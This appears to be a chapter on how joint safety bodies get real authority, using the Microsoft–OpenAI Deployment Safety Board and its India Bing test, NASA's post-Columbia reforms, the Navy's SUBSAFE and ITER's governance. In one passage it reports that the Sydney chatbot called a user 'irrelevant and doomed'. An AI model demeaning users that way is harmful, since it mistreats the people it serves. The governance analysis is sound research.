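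An organisation may be able to enforce a safety decision without a court if it controls something its partner needs. In AI projects this is usually money, computing power or the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it. Money and computing power have to be supplied month after month, so the supplier can stop. A copy of the weights keeps working after the developer changes its mind, unless the developer can disable it remotely or get it back. A developer can therefore keep the power to withdraw access by letting testers reach its model only through its own servers, a power it mostly gives up if it hands over a copy.

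The remaining possibility is to exclude a partner from the project or from the next model. This depends on whether the others can manage without that partner. Ten companies that share a standard could probably expel one and continue. With only two partners, expulsion ends the project, and each knows that the other would rather avoid it.

### Formal and real authority

A body with every right on the list may still not control what happens. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. They explain the gap between the two in terms of information.

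In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one is bad enough that nobody would choose at random. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. Both probabilities rise with effort, which each would rather avoid. The superior always makes the final decision, so there are three possible outcomes.

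- With probability E, the superior is informed and picks the project he or she likes best.
- With probability (1 − E)e, only the subordinate is informed. The subordinate proposes a favourite, and the superior approves it, because their interests overlap enough for the proposal to be better than doing nothing.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither is informed and they do nothing.

Suppose the superior is busy and is informed in 20 per cent of cases, while the subordinate is informed in 90 per cent. The superior's own choice then prevails in 20 per cent of cases. The subordinate's prevails in 72 per cent, because the superior could refuse the proposal but has no grounds for doing so. In the remaining 8 per cent, neither is informed and nothing happens.

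In the model, the subordinate has less reason to investigate when the superior investigates more, because the subordinate's findings matter only when the superior has none. If b is what the subordinate gains when his or her favourite project goes ahead, the benefit of a little more effort by the subordinate is (1 − E)b, which falls from 0.8b to 0.2b as E rises from 0.2 to 0.8. A safety board that inspected everything itself might thus find the developer's staff inspecting less. This is less of a concern if the board refuses to consider a release without the developer's own test results, since the staff then have to do the tests to get the release they want.

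Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that give subordinates more real authority, including overloaded superiors, urgent decisions and having several superiors. A joint release board could easily meet all three, since its members have other jobs, the product has a launch date, and each company's members may assume that the other side has read the file.

Approving a proposal one doesn't understand makes sense only if such proposals are, on average, better than doing nothing. A board that fears a dangerous release could instead refuse everything it can't assess. That would give it real power to stop work, but no better idea of which releases were dangerous.

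Testimony at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman shows the information problem inside one company. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that the board relied on the company's leadership to keep it informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them, according to Piedmont Exedra. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in a deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board's review, and that this was untrue. If she is right, a senior manager was told of a waiver that nobody had granted. A board's power to refuse waivers does not prevent this unless staff have to see the waiver itself before they proceed. Musk runs a competing AI company, and his lawyers chose evidence that suited his case, but Murati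 was testifying under oath about a conversation she had been part of.

Dependence on staff, as well as information, can separate formal from real authority. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their right to dismiss Altman. The vast majority of the staff threatened to resign, and he returned after five days, while most of the old board left (Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, 2024). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that the board's stated reason had not been enough for him as the head of an investor in OpenAI, and that he had feared a mass departure of employees (The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*). The directors had the legal power to decide alone, but they couldn't make the decision last because the company could not run without its staff.

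### The Deployment Safety Board and the India test

The joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI is the best-known attempt by two AI companies to decide on releases together. According to Microsoft, the board's job included finding out what a new model could do. The teams that wanted to release a model also prepared the documents the board reviewed, so the board depended on them for much of its information, much like the superior in the economists' model. In its account, Microsoft does not explain who sat on the board, how it settled disagreements, or what would happen if one company went ahead without it.

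The test in India came to light in pieces over more than three years, and Microsoft's account of it changed.

OpenAI had shared its next model with Microsoft by the summer of 2022, and Microsoft began exploring how to use it in Bing. On 23 November a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) found the post the following February and could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were authentic, though they resembled what users of the new Bing were then seeing. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new chatbot and told reporters that it had been based on earlier models, which the company had been testing in India since late 2020. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not revealing the Indian tests at the outset.

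Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023. The product ran partly on GPT-4, according to Microsoft's own guide to it (Microsoft, 2023), so members of the public were using the model through a partner's product before OpenAI publicly released it in March. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), OpenAI had warned Microsoft to go slowly because it might take time to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers, but Microsoft went ahead anyway. OpenAI's role therefore fits the "consulted" grade on the list.

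In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said he had been told that Microsoft tested the new Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. His account appeared in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished.

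Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this. He said that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. OpenAI's spokeswoman defended the company's safety record in general terms. Platformer noted at the time that the claim about the Indian tests was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint, and that Microsoft disputed it.

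In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz supported Kokotajlo's account, drawing on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. After publication, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam Online. If so, Microsoft had left its denial uncorrected for 22 months.

As far as Madhyamam Online reports it, the confirmation covers the model but not the missing clearance. The evidence for the missing clearance is still Kokotajlo's account, which he heard from others, and The New Yorker's interviews and documents. The breach is likely, because two independent accounts describe it and no available record shows that the board approved the test. Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" fits poorly with Microsoft's own paper, which dates the joint board's processes to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models they covered, though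 the same reviewers may have worked under another name. Microsoft may also have thought that the trial did not need to go to the board. The agreed thresholds triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", and a company in a hurry could argue that a limited trial was neither. Microsoft has not made that argument in any public statement, but a waiver rule needs to prevent it by defining what counts as a release.

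OpenAI's directors were no better informed. The New Yorker reported that McCauley learned of the test informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that the breach was "kind of completely ignored". Yet OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, so somebody at the company must have known about it beforehand. It looks as though those who knew could not stop Microsoft, while the directors, who had more power, were unaware of the plan.

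### Which source of power was missing

No law in 2022 required the board's approval. There may have been a contract, but its terms are not public, and none of the accounts mentions a penalty. OpenAI could hardly have threatened to exclude Microsoft over a trial in one country either, because it was negotiating for a $10 billion investment from Microsoft, which it received in 2023. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021, and it sold OpenAI computing power at a steep discount. Two months after the complaint on the support forum, Fortune (2023) reported from documents on the new investment that Altman and his team would in effect have to hand control of OpenAI to Microsoft until the money had been paid back with a profit. "Control" is Fortune's word for the financial terms, and it doesn't show that Microsoft could give OpenAI orders about safety.

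The remaining way to make a safety decision binding is to control a shared resource. Microsoft already had most of what it needed for the trial: OpenAI's new model, servers to run it on, and a search engine with users in India. The board had nothing that Microsoft needed to get from it before starting.

This probably mattered most. Better reporting would have helped, since the board found out from users' complaints, but on Kokotajlo's account the board did eventually learn of the test and still let the wider release go ahead. A technical lock would have been harder to ignore, for example if OpenAI had kept the model on its own servers and opened it to live traffic only with the board's written approval. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers, so Microsoft's engineers might have been able to get round such a lock, but they would have had to do it knowingly. A dispute about whether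 a trial counts as a release would also have come up before the trial instead of two years later.

The case is awkward evidence for premise 2 because the public record doesn't settle whether the board had the right to forbid the test or was only a place to consult. If it had that right, Microsoft's disregard of it suggests that a formal right does little without a means of enforcing it. If the board was only consultative, the case shows how easily a partner can bypass such a body, but little about what a binding one would achieve. Either way, the premise needs a condition. A joint body can enforce safety duties if it, or somebody acting for it, controls something the partners can't proceed without, or can make proceeding leave them worse off. Anthropic met this condition with its testers, but OpenAI does not seem to have met it with Microsoft, which supplied its money and computers.

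### What became of the board

It is unclear whether the board still exists. Microsoft expected its process to evolve, and Shaw's remark in June 2024 implies that some safety board was operating then. Neither company appears to have announced closing or replacing the board.

Later agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI, including the one of April 2026, have mostly concerned money, cloud services and intellectual property. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. This gave an outside body a say over both companies, but on a question that affected their commercial terms, not on whether a model was safe to release.

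Outsiders can see one review at each company. OpenAI reviews its models before release, and Microsoft already had a separate check for its own products in 2023. Each company can therefore refuse to release a model itself, but it is less clear how either could stop the other from selling a model that both already offer. This matters in practice because Microsoft launched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own platform, Foundry, in the same week that OpenAI began releasing the model (Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*). If OpenAI withdrew Astra over a serious fault, contract terms that aren't public would determine whether Microsoft had to do the same.

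## Keeping the authority independent of schedule and budget

A safety body that can enforce a hold still has to be willing to order one. Under Premise 3, it should be more willing if its money and its staff's careers don't depend on the project finishing on time. Embedded evaluators at AI companies are too new to test this, but NASA, the American space agency, has been reorganising its safety staff since a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. It later lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, with seven people on each. Both times, investigators found that the people responsible for safety had depended too much on the programme they were checking.

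### How the Shuttle programme came to approve its own exceptions

As Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up during re-entry 16 days later. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the accident to NASA's organisation as much as to the foam. The Shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, budget and technical requirements, and could grant waivers from those requirements. A manager could therefore waive a requirement that would delay a launch. The board thought cost and schedule could easily sway such decisions without anyone intending it.

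NASA listed 5,396 hazards for the shuttle. In 4,222 of them, a failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and the programme had granted waivers for 3,233 of these, about three in four. The waivers were not necessarily reckless, since NASA granted them when it couldn't redesign or replace a part. But more than a third had gone ten years without review, and a waiver that nobody reviews is in effect a permanent change to the requirement. A committee had warned in 1988 that the waiver decisions were subjective and that the reasons given for them leaned towards showing that the design was safe.

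The Shuttle programme also paid for most of its own safety checks, buying them from safety offices at NASA's field centres, so its budget affected how much checking it got. At the Johnson Space Center, one official held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters. He ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters and also advised the Shuttle's manager on safety, so he had to assess his own work. Like the Shuttle programme, AI developers that hire outside firms to test their models decide how much testing to buy.

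The foam strike on Columbia should not have been a surprise, because a piece of foam had hit one of the Shuttle's booster rockets in October 2002. Managers cleared the next flight by restating earlier assessments of foam loss, and they didn't discuss the October strike when they reviewed Columbia's readiness. During Columbia's flight, the head of the mission management team looked up the earlier reasoning and called it "lousy" in an email. The programme was meanwhile under pressure to launch a part of the International Space Station on time.

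Engineers assessing the damage to Columbia asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that could have shown it. They relied on a computer model called Crater, although the foam that hit the shuttle was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. The safety staff attached to the teams said very little. In the accident investigation board's view, NASA had reversed the burden of proof, because people who want to go ahead with dangerous work should have to show that it is safe.

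This is good evidence that a dependent safety staff can fail to resist schedule pressure, but weaker evidence that independence would have saved Columbia. The safety staff had no separate money, no power to stop a flight and little capacity to do their own analysis, so we can't tell from the accident which of these weaknesses mattered most. Over 22 years, NASA had also come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem, and an independent office staffed by people with the same experience might have seen them the same way.

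NASA had already tried to make its safety staff independent. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission asked for a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency and no other programme responsibilities. NASA set up the office the next month but didn't give its head that authority, and safety work at the centres still depended on programme money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, suggested funding the safety offices centrally, but NASA did not. A 1996 contract moved much of the responsibility for safety to a private company. In 2002 a task force found that NASA still had no truly independent safety function able to halt a critical part of a mission.

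### What the board wanted instead

The board considered asking for better procedures, which it thought would help only so much, and grounding the Shuttle for good. It chose to change who held authority over the Shuttle's technology. Recommendation R7.5-1 called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority, which was to do at least the following:

- develop and maintain technical standards for every part of the programme
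- be the only body able to grant waivers from those standards
- analyse trends and risks, from single subsystems up to the whole enterprise
- own the systems for analysing possible failures and reporting hazards
- analyse the hazards that arise when parts of the Shuttle interact
- decide what counts as an anomaly
- verify independently that a shuttle is ready to launch
- approve the arrangements for recertifying the Shuttle.

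NASA headquarters was to fund the authority directly, and the authority was to have no connection to or responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs. It could therefore refuse a waiver without having to find the money for a redesign. A related recommendation was for the headquarters safety office to command the Shuttle's safety organisation directly and have its own resources.

The power to define an anomaly could have mattered a great deal, though it looks minor. NASA's problem database recorded a foam strike only if somebody had declared it an "in-flight anomaly", which hid how often strikes happened. Whoever made that declaration could decide whether anyone would study the problem. The definition of a "release" may have mattered in the same way in Microsoft's India test.

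The power to analyse interactions addressed a gap of the kind described in premise 1. Nobody in the programme's management was responsible for assessing the risks of the Shuttle as a whole. The main contractor had passed hazard analysis to Boeing, and by 2001 the programme required Boeing to analyse only the Shuttle's subsystems.

The 2002 task force had proposed a simpler arrangement: an independent safety function would hold one of three "keys" to a launch, alongside NASA and its contractor. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to shut down launch preparations. With a third key, the safety function can veto a launch at the end, when the hardware has been built and refusing is most expensive. An authority that owns the standards can object years earlier, while changes are still cheap, so objecting may take less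 courage.

### From warrant holders back to the engineering departments

NASA's first response was close to the recommendation. Under a policy of July 2005, its chief engineer held technical authority for the whole agency and delegated parts of it to named specialists through "technical warrants". Three warrant holders covered the Shuttle's orbiter, propulsion and ground operations. A fourth covered the space station, and others covered engineering disciplines across the agency.

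Warrant holders set standards in their fields and approved any departures from them, with help from trusted engineers across NASA. They could not report to a programme manager or draw on programme funds, so they charged their time to a common pool. Their authority on human safety equalled the programme manager's, and NASA headquarters settled disagreements. The manager still decided how to balance cost and schedule.

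NASA called this the Independent Technical Authority, but it didn't last long. Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, redirected it after the first Shuttle flight since the accident. By spring 2006 NASA was replacing the warrant holders with its centres' existing engineering departments and a chief engineer for each project. It also dropped "independent" from the name.

NASA's main reason was that the people doing the technical work would understand it best and would know clearly who was responsible for it. A whole department would own the requirements in its discipline, so the requirements would no longer depend on one specialist. NASA also thought it lacked broad technical expertise. It planned to appoint senior experts called Technical Fellows, who would advise on their disciplines but have no technical authority. Griffin complained that some engineers believed they owned every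 requirement, including those on what a mission should achieve. He put engineering in charge of the requirements for safe operation and left the performance requirements to the programmes.

The change kept much of what the board wanted. A programme manager still couldn't alter the technical requirements for safe operation, and the engineers who set them worked in a separate chain of command. But the same department now supplied a project's engineers and approved the standards they worked to. NASA had decided that the department's knowledge of the work was worth some loss of independence. The department probably knew more about the work than a warrant holder at another centre, but it also had more reason to sympathise with colleagues trying to meet a deadline.

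NASA had appointed a task group to check how it carried out the board's recommendations before the Shuttle flew again. In August 2005, seven of the group's members published a separate statement saying that NASA's leaders had disappointed them by not setting the high standards they had expected after Columbia. They thought that launch dates had shaped technical decisions and that managers had not always insisted on rigorous analysis. The board had described the same habits two years earlier. The policy on warrant holders was only a month old, so it was too early to tell whether the new authority could change them.

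### Who can overrule whom

Griffin's 2006 rules required three parties to sign before a flight, each reporting to the administrator through its own chain of command.

1. The technical authority certified that the requirements were good enough for safe operation.
2. The programme manager certified that the programme had met them.
3. The safety and mission assurance office certified that the manager had complied.

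An engineer who disagreed with the programme could take the matter to the project's chief engineer and then up through the engineering department to the director of the centre. A dispute about safety also went to the head of safety at headquarters. If the two sides still disagreed, the administrator decided, because the chains of command first met at that level. The programme had the final say on what a mission should achieve unless the administrator's office overruled it, which Griffin said should be a major event.

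NASA has since written the procedure into its project rules. Both sides first record the facts they agree on and the reasons they disagree, then present the case to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal as far as the administrator. Where lives are at risk, the technical authorities must agree that the risk is acceptable, the crew or their representatives must consent, and the programme manager must formally accept the risk.

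These rules make it hard to ignore an objection, but an objection doesn't automatically stop the work. The manager may continue at the project's own risk while the dispute goes up the management chain, provided the next level knows. This is sensible when the work can be undone, as with a design that engineers can still change. It would be a poor rule for an AI test with an open internet connection, because the harm might be done before anyone heard the appeal.

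The new arrangement soon faced a conflict between safety and schedule. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until the agency had dealt with more of the foam on the shuttle's fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. He argued that waiting would put more schedule pressure on later flights, and that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials didn't appeal, partly because of that refuge, and Discovery flew safely in July.

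Both officials put the hazard ahead of the launch date and said so formally, as premise 3 predicts. The flight still went ahead because Griffin, who was above them, was responsible for the schedule as well as for safety. The safe return doesn't settle who was right, since risky launches usually succeed. The case shows that an authority's independence is limited by the independence of whoever can overrule it. Some overruling may be desirable, though, because Griffin weighed a risk to later flights that neither official was responsible for managing.

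At NASA, someone at the top could at least settle the dispute. In an AI project shared by two companies, the safety staff's objection would go to two chief executives, each responsible for a different schedule, with nobody above them to decide.

The Shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without another loss before it retired in 2011, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about two in three even with no improvement. NASA also modified the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, and either change could have reduced the risk regardless of the chain of command.

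Technical authority is still a problem at NASA. According to NASA's announcement of the report, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's annual report for 2025 listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, alongside workforce, acquisition and budgets. The panel is an outside committee that Congress created after the 1967 fire. According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, budget cuts will leave the agency with its smallest staff since 1960, while a shift to buying commercial services makes it less clear who is accountable for safety. Even an authority with full formal independence can do little if it has too few engineers to understand what it is approving.

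### The Navy's separation of powers

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took much of its inspiration from the US Navy. The submarine Thresher sank in April 1963, killing everyone aboard. Two months later the Navy began SUBSAFE, a programme to keep submarines from flooding and help them recover if they flood. The Navy limited how deep each submarine could dive and how it could manoeuvre until it passed a new certification, and accepted a less capable fleet in the meantime.

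SUBSAFE divides control of a submarine project among three parties. A programme manager runs the project and has to watch its cost and schedule, a separate technical authority has the final say on technical requirements, and a third organisation checks that the submarine and its paperwork comply. The manager needs approval from both of the other parties to depart from a requirement. The Navy grants few waivers, and the board found SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget pressure.

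SUBSAFE goes further than independent inspection because the manager has to persuade two organisations that have no launch or delivery date to protect. An inspector who finds a fault has to convince the manager that it matters, usually with less information than the manager has. SUBSAFE's requirements are also few and clear enough for a project to meet, which probably helps, because people who regularly face impossible requirements come to see waivers as routine.

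Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. Since SUBSAFE began it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE certified.

But several things changed in or around 1963. Nearly all the earlier losses were diesel-electric submarines, many of them small and old, and some sank after collisions, which SUBSAFE was not designed to prevent. The later fleet became mostly nuclear-powered and much better built. Besides dividing authority, SUBSAFE brought new engineering standards, better records and training based on past accidents. A navy that made all these other changes but kept one manager in charge might have done as well, though no such navy exists for comparison. The Navy also started the programme straight after a disaster, when it would have been unusually careful under any structure.

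Two other organisations impressed the board. Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, which is longer than the schedule of many individual projects. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, reported that 2.9 per cent of the launches it was involved in failed, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector. This is the closest the board comes to offering a comparison group, but the Air Force may also have used more reliable rockets and spent more on preparing them. The figures also come from a briefing at the corporation's own forum.

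Together, these cases make it likely that separating technical decisions from schedule and budget helps. They don't show how much of the good record comes from the separation and how much from money, training and long experience. The board also chose these organisations because they had done well. It did not look for organisations with the same structure and a poor record, which would be more informative.

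### Knowledge, responsibility and a single point of failure

An authority outside a project may know too little to make good decisions. NASA's safety staff had this problem before Columbia. They could approve the engineers' analysis without properly checking it, or argue in a meeting against people who nearly always had more information. The power to stop the work would have given them formal authority but little real authority.

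The Aerospace Corporation pays for a second set of experts. When the board studied it, the corporation had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, and followed each rocket from the design requirements until after the flight. Naval Reactors regularly moves its headquarters staff into field posts so that they stay familiar with the work. Both methods are expensive, and a small AI consortium could hardly copy the first. A cheaper option is to refuse approval until the project supplies the evidence, although the authority still needs enough skill to recognise bad evidence. NASA gave authority to engineers who already knew the projects, which cost less than building a second workforce but brought the engineers closer to the people they were checking.

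Giving a special authority responsibility for safety may also lead everyone else to stop looking after it. The board's finding about NASA gives some support to this concern. NASA had separated safety engineering from ordinary engineering, where it was too weak to influence the Shuttle's design. Engineers could treat safety as a form to complete after the real decisions. Naval Reactors avoids this by making the people who own the technical requirements responsible for safety, rather than a separate office. The three certifications at NASA had a similar purpose. The programme manager had to sign that the programme had met the requirements. This couldn't ensure that the manager was careful, but it let investigators know whom to ask and prevented the manager from claiming later that safety was somebody else's job.

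Concentrating power also creates a new weakness. Under R7.5-1, the same body would have written the standards, granted every waiver and decided what counted as an anomaly. If it had shared NASA's belief that foam was harmless, no other body would have had the right to overrule it. The board had criticised the official who held four roles at Johnson as a single point of failure.

SUBSAFE reduces this danger by requiring two separate approvals for a departure. Adding more approvals could introduce new risks, since the board warned that every extra layer of protection makes an organisation more complex, and that the complexity can itself cause failures. Naval Reactors relies partly on its leaders encouraging minority opinions. When nobody disagrees with a proposal, management has to examine it critically itself. The engineers who asked for pictures of Columbia had the right expertise and a good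 leader, but almost no direct connection to the managers who made the decision. A technical authority that heard only from those managers would have missed the request too.

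## Authority over partners that build and pay for their own parts

NASA's administrator could end a dispute about a launch because both sides worked for him. The head of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has no such power over the people who make most of its parts. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building ITER together, and each has its own staff, budget and contracts for the work. ITER is therefore a fairly hard test of premise 4, which holds that partners like these will comply with a central authority.

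### How the members share the work

The central body, the ITER Organization, writes the technical specifications, checks quality, assembles the reactor and will eventually run it. It is the nuclear operator under French law, so it answers to the French nuclear regulator for the safety of the whole installation, including parts it did not buy. A Director-General leads the organization. According to ITER's *Governance*, a Council of representatives from the seven members appoints the Director-General and senior staff and approves the annual budget.

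Each member also has a domestic agency, which is legally separate from the ITER Organization and hires the companies that make that member's parts. Europe bears 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and the other six members 9.1 per cent each, according to Nuclear Engineering International, but little of this is cash. Fusion for Energy, the European agency, puts the cash share at only about 10 per cent in its *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. The rest is in-kind contributions, which are parts or services that a member supplies instead of paying into a common budget. The members accepted some inefficiency because they wanted their own companies to learn how to build a fusion reactor. Factories in six countries made the superconducting cable for the magnets, as Science (2014) reported.

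The central organisation keeps some control through a system of credits. It signs an agreement with a domestic agency for each package of work and releases credits as the agency reaches the milestones. The credits count towards the member's promised share. Their nominal value is fixed and doesn't rise if a part costs more than expected. The central organisation can refuse credit for a bad part, but the domestic agency is the one that buys the part from the manufacturer.

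The vacuum vessel shows how a design change could stall. This doughnut-shaped steel chamber, in which the fusion will take place, consists of nine sectors that workers will weld together on site. In 2015 Europe was due to make seven sectors and South Korea two, with different manufacturers, techniques and tolerances. Suppose the central designers want to move an opening in the vessel's wall by a few centimetres to make room for a pipe. They can rewrite the specification, but both agencies then have to go back to their manufacturers, who want more time and money. The central organisation has no budget for this, and the agencies have to justify extra spending to their own governments. Either agency can argue that the change is unnecessary or that somebody else should pay. If the dispute reaches the Council, that agency's government has a seat there and can block a decision on its own. Meanwhile,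 the companies making the surrounding magnets don't know what shape to allow for.

Bernard Bigot, who became Director-General in March 2015, wrote in Nature that year that such exchanges over the vessel had already cost ITER tens of millions of euros. Fusion for Energy, one of the agencies paying for parts, complained that the central organisation decided the design while the agencies paid for the consequences, and that until 2015 there was no adequate way to compensate them.

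### The 2013 assessment

The treaty behind ITER requires an outside assessment of its management every two years. William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the 2013 assessment. The Council allowed only a few senior people to read the full report, but the executive summary leaked. It warned that ITER was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014).

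Madia's team found that the Council acted only on unanimous decisions, which had greatly increased costs and delays. Domestic agencies that disagreed with the central managers sometimes bypassed them and used their governments' delegates to put pressure on the managers. The schedules reflected a politically desired completion date more than what anyone could deliver. The central organisation was also weak at project management, and its late and changing designs held up the agencies. By then the expected completion date had slipped from 2016 to 2020, and the estimated cost had tripled to at least €16 billion.

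The team made 11 recommendations, including replacing the Director-General sooner than planned, cutting the number of senior managers, drawing up a realistic schedule and simplifying the bureaucracy. According to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014), the team also wanted a stronger nuclear safety culture and better systems engineering, which is the work of making separately designed parts function together. The need for unanimity had been much of the problem, but in February 2014 every member of the Council approved reforms in response to all the recommendations.

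A 2011 review had raised many of the same issues. Robert Iotti, then the Council's chairman, said that the Council took them seriously only the second time. This suggests that ITER had lacked willingness to act as well as formal power. Osamu Motojima, the Director-General from 2010, asked the Council for more authority in a December 2013 presentation (Motojima, 2013). He also said that he had sometimes been unable to appoint the most qualified people to senior posts regardless of nationality. Iotti replied that Motojima had been able to do so but had not always been willing to resist political pressure.

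A member could also stop paying. In April 2014 Dianne Feinstein, the senator whose subcommittee funded the American contribution to ITER, threatened to cut the $150 million that the government had requested for the following year. Reforming ITER's management could not have given its Director-General control over the Senate's funding decisions.

### What changed in 2015

Bigot had run France's atomic energy commission for 12 years. He took the job on the condition that the Director-General would have full authority over the whole project, and in March 2015 the Council appointed him and endorsed his plan. The domestic agencies remained legally separate, but Bigot placed them on an equal footing with the central organisation's own departments. He also formed teams of 20 to 50 people from the agencies and the central organisation to work on particular technical problems.

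Disputes were to go to a new Executive Project Board. ITER had already tried a similar-sounding board, which Motojima set up the day after his appointment and described in *Implementing the Project Board* (2010). The two boards had different attendees and different purposes.

| | Project Board, 2010 | Executive Project Board, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The Director-General and six deputies, with others by invitation | The Director-General, central managers and the heads of the domestic agencies |
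| Meetings | Usually weekly, for one to two hours | At least monthly |
| Purpose | To share information and help the Director-General decide | To settle disputes and make decisions for the whole project |

The difference in membership probably mattered more than the name. Under the old structure, each deputy ran a department at headquarters and officially represented a member. A deputy could therefore pass on a member's objection but couldn't change that member's contract with a manufacturer, whereas the people on the 2015 board could. In October 2014, shortly before Bigot arrived, ITER had also created a Chief Executive Team with authority over critical schedule problems, according to ITER's annual report, but his board soon took over this role.

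Bigot also argued that authority requires the financial means to exercise it. A new Reserve Fund, financed by the members in proportion to their shares, would compensate an agency when a change ordered from the centre raised its costs. He thought that such a fund should be about 20 per cent of fabrication costs and that it had been naive not to create one earlier. In the example of the opening in the vessel wall, the agencies could now argue about whether to move it without each fearing that it would have to pay the whole bill.

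The clearest success of the new authority was with the buildings. Europe was responsible for the complex that will house the reactor, and had agreed to start construction with the requirements for only the first floor. The central organisation was to send the requirements for the other seven in stages, but they came late and kept changing. In June 2015 Bigot blocked further changes affecting the buildings' design. By the end of the year Fusion for Energy had finalised the design of the first three levels and approved that of the fourth.

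This is good evidence that one person with the power to decide can end a costly argument. It is weaker evidence for premise 4, because Europe wanted the changes to stop. Those who had to give way were mainly designers in Bigot's own organisation, and any agency that still needed the building changed to fit its equipment. Members gave up a little more through the Reserve Fund, since each contributed money that might benefit another, but the fund's purpose was to make complying cheaper. Partners have good reason to comply when they get their costs back, and a project can plan on that, but it doesn't show that they would obey an order that left them worse off.

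"Full authority" also had limits. Bigot could not spend a member's budget or dismiss the head of its agency, and the Council still had to approve the overall schedule. His article in Nature describes no procedure for when an agency refused to accept a decision, and he added that ITER would succeed only with the political support of all seven members.

### Faster progress and faulty parts

The project sped up. The European agency's schedule index, which compares milestones reached with milestones planned, rose from an average of 63 per cent in 2014 to 78 per cent in 2015. Bigot can't take all the credit, since the agency also got a new acting director the month he arrived. In November 2016 the Council endorsed a new schedule, under which the reactor would produce its first plasma (the hot charged gas in which fusion happens) in 2025. A year later ITER had completed half of the construction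 work needed for first plasma. Europe had met all its milestones due by the end of 2017, according to the European Commission's *Mid-term progress report in accordance with Article 5b of the Council Decision* (2019).

But the schedule left no time for anything to go wrong. Independent reviewers had confirmed 2025 as the earliest technically feasible date and noted that it assumed the project could overcome every risk. Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* reported that ITER's leaders first warned in 2020 that they could not meet the 2025 date.

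Then two kinds of defect appeared in parts that had already reached the site. The edges of the first vacuum vessel sectors were the wrong shape, so the automated welding tools could not join them as planned. The worst of the three affected sectors needed an estimated 400 kilograms of added metal. The second defect was in the thermal shield, a layer of cooled panels around the vessel. A test in late 2021 revealed a leak, which engineers traced to corrosion cracks in the cooling pipes. Chlorine left over from silver-plating and stresses from bending and welding the pipes had together caused the cracks, according to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026).

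The French regulator, then called ASN, was already holding up the next stage of assembly. In November 2013 it had ordered that ITER could not weld the first two sectors together until it had proved certain points about safety, because nobody could easily undo that weld. ITER expected ASN to lift the hold on 1 February 2022. A week before, ASN declined. Perrier (2022), in *Tokamak assembly hold point*, written as ITER's head of safety and quality, lists three open issues:

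- whether the concrete slab under the reactor could bear the final weight in extreme conditions
- whether the shielding would keep radiation at safe levels wherever people might be
- whether ITER could weld the sectors properly given what Perrier called "limited dimensional nonconformities".

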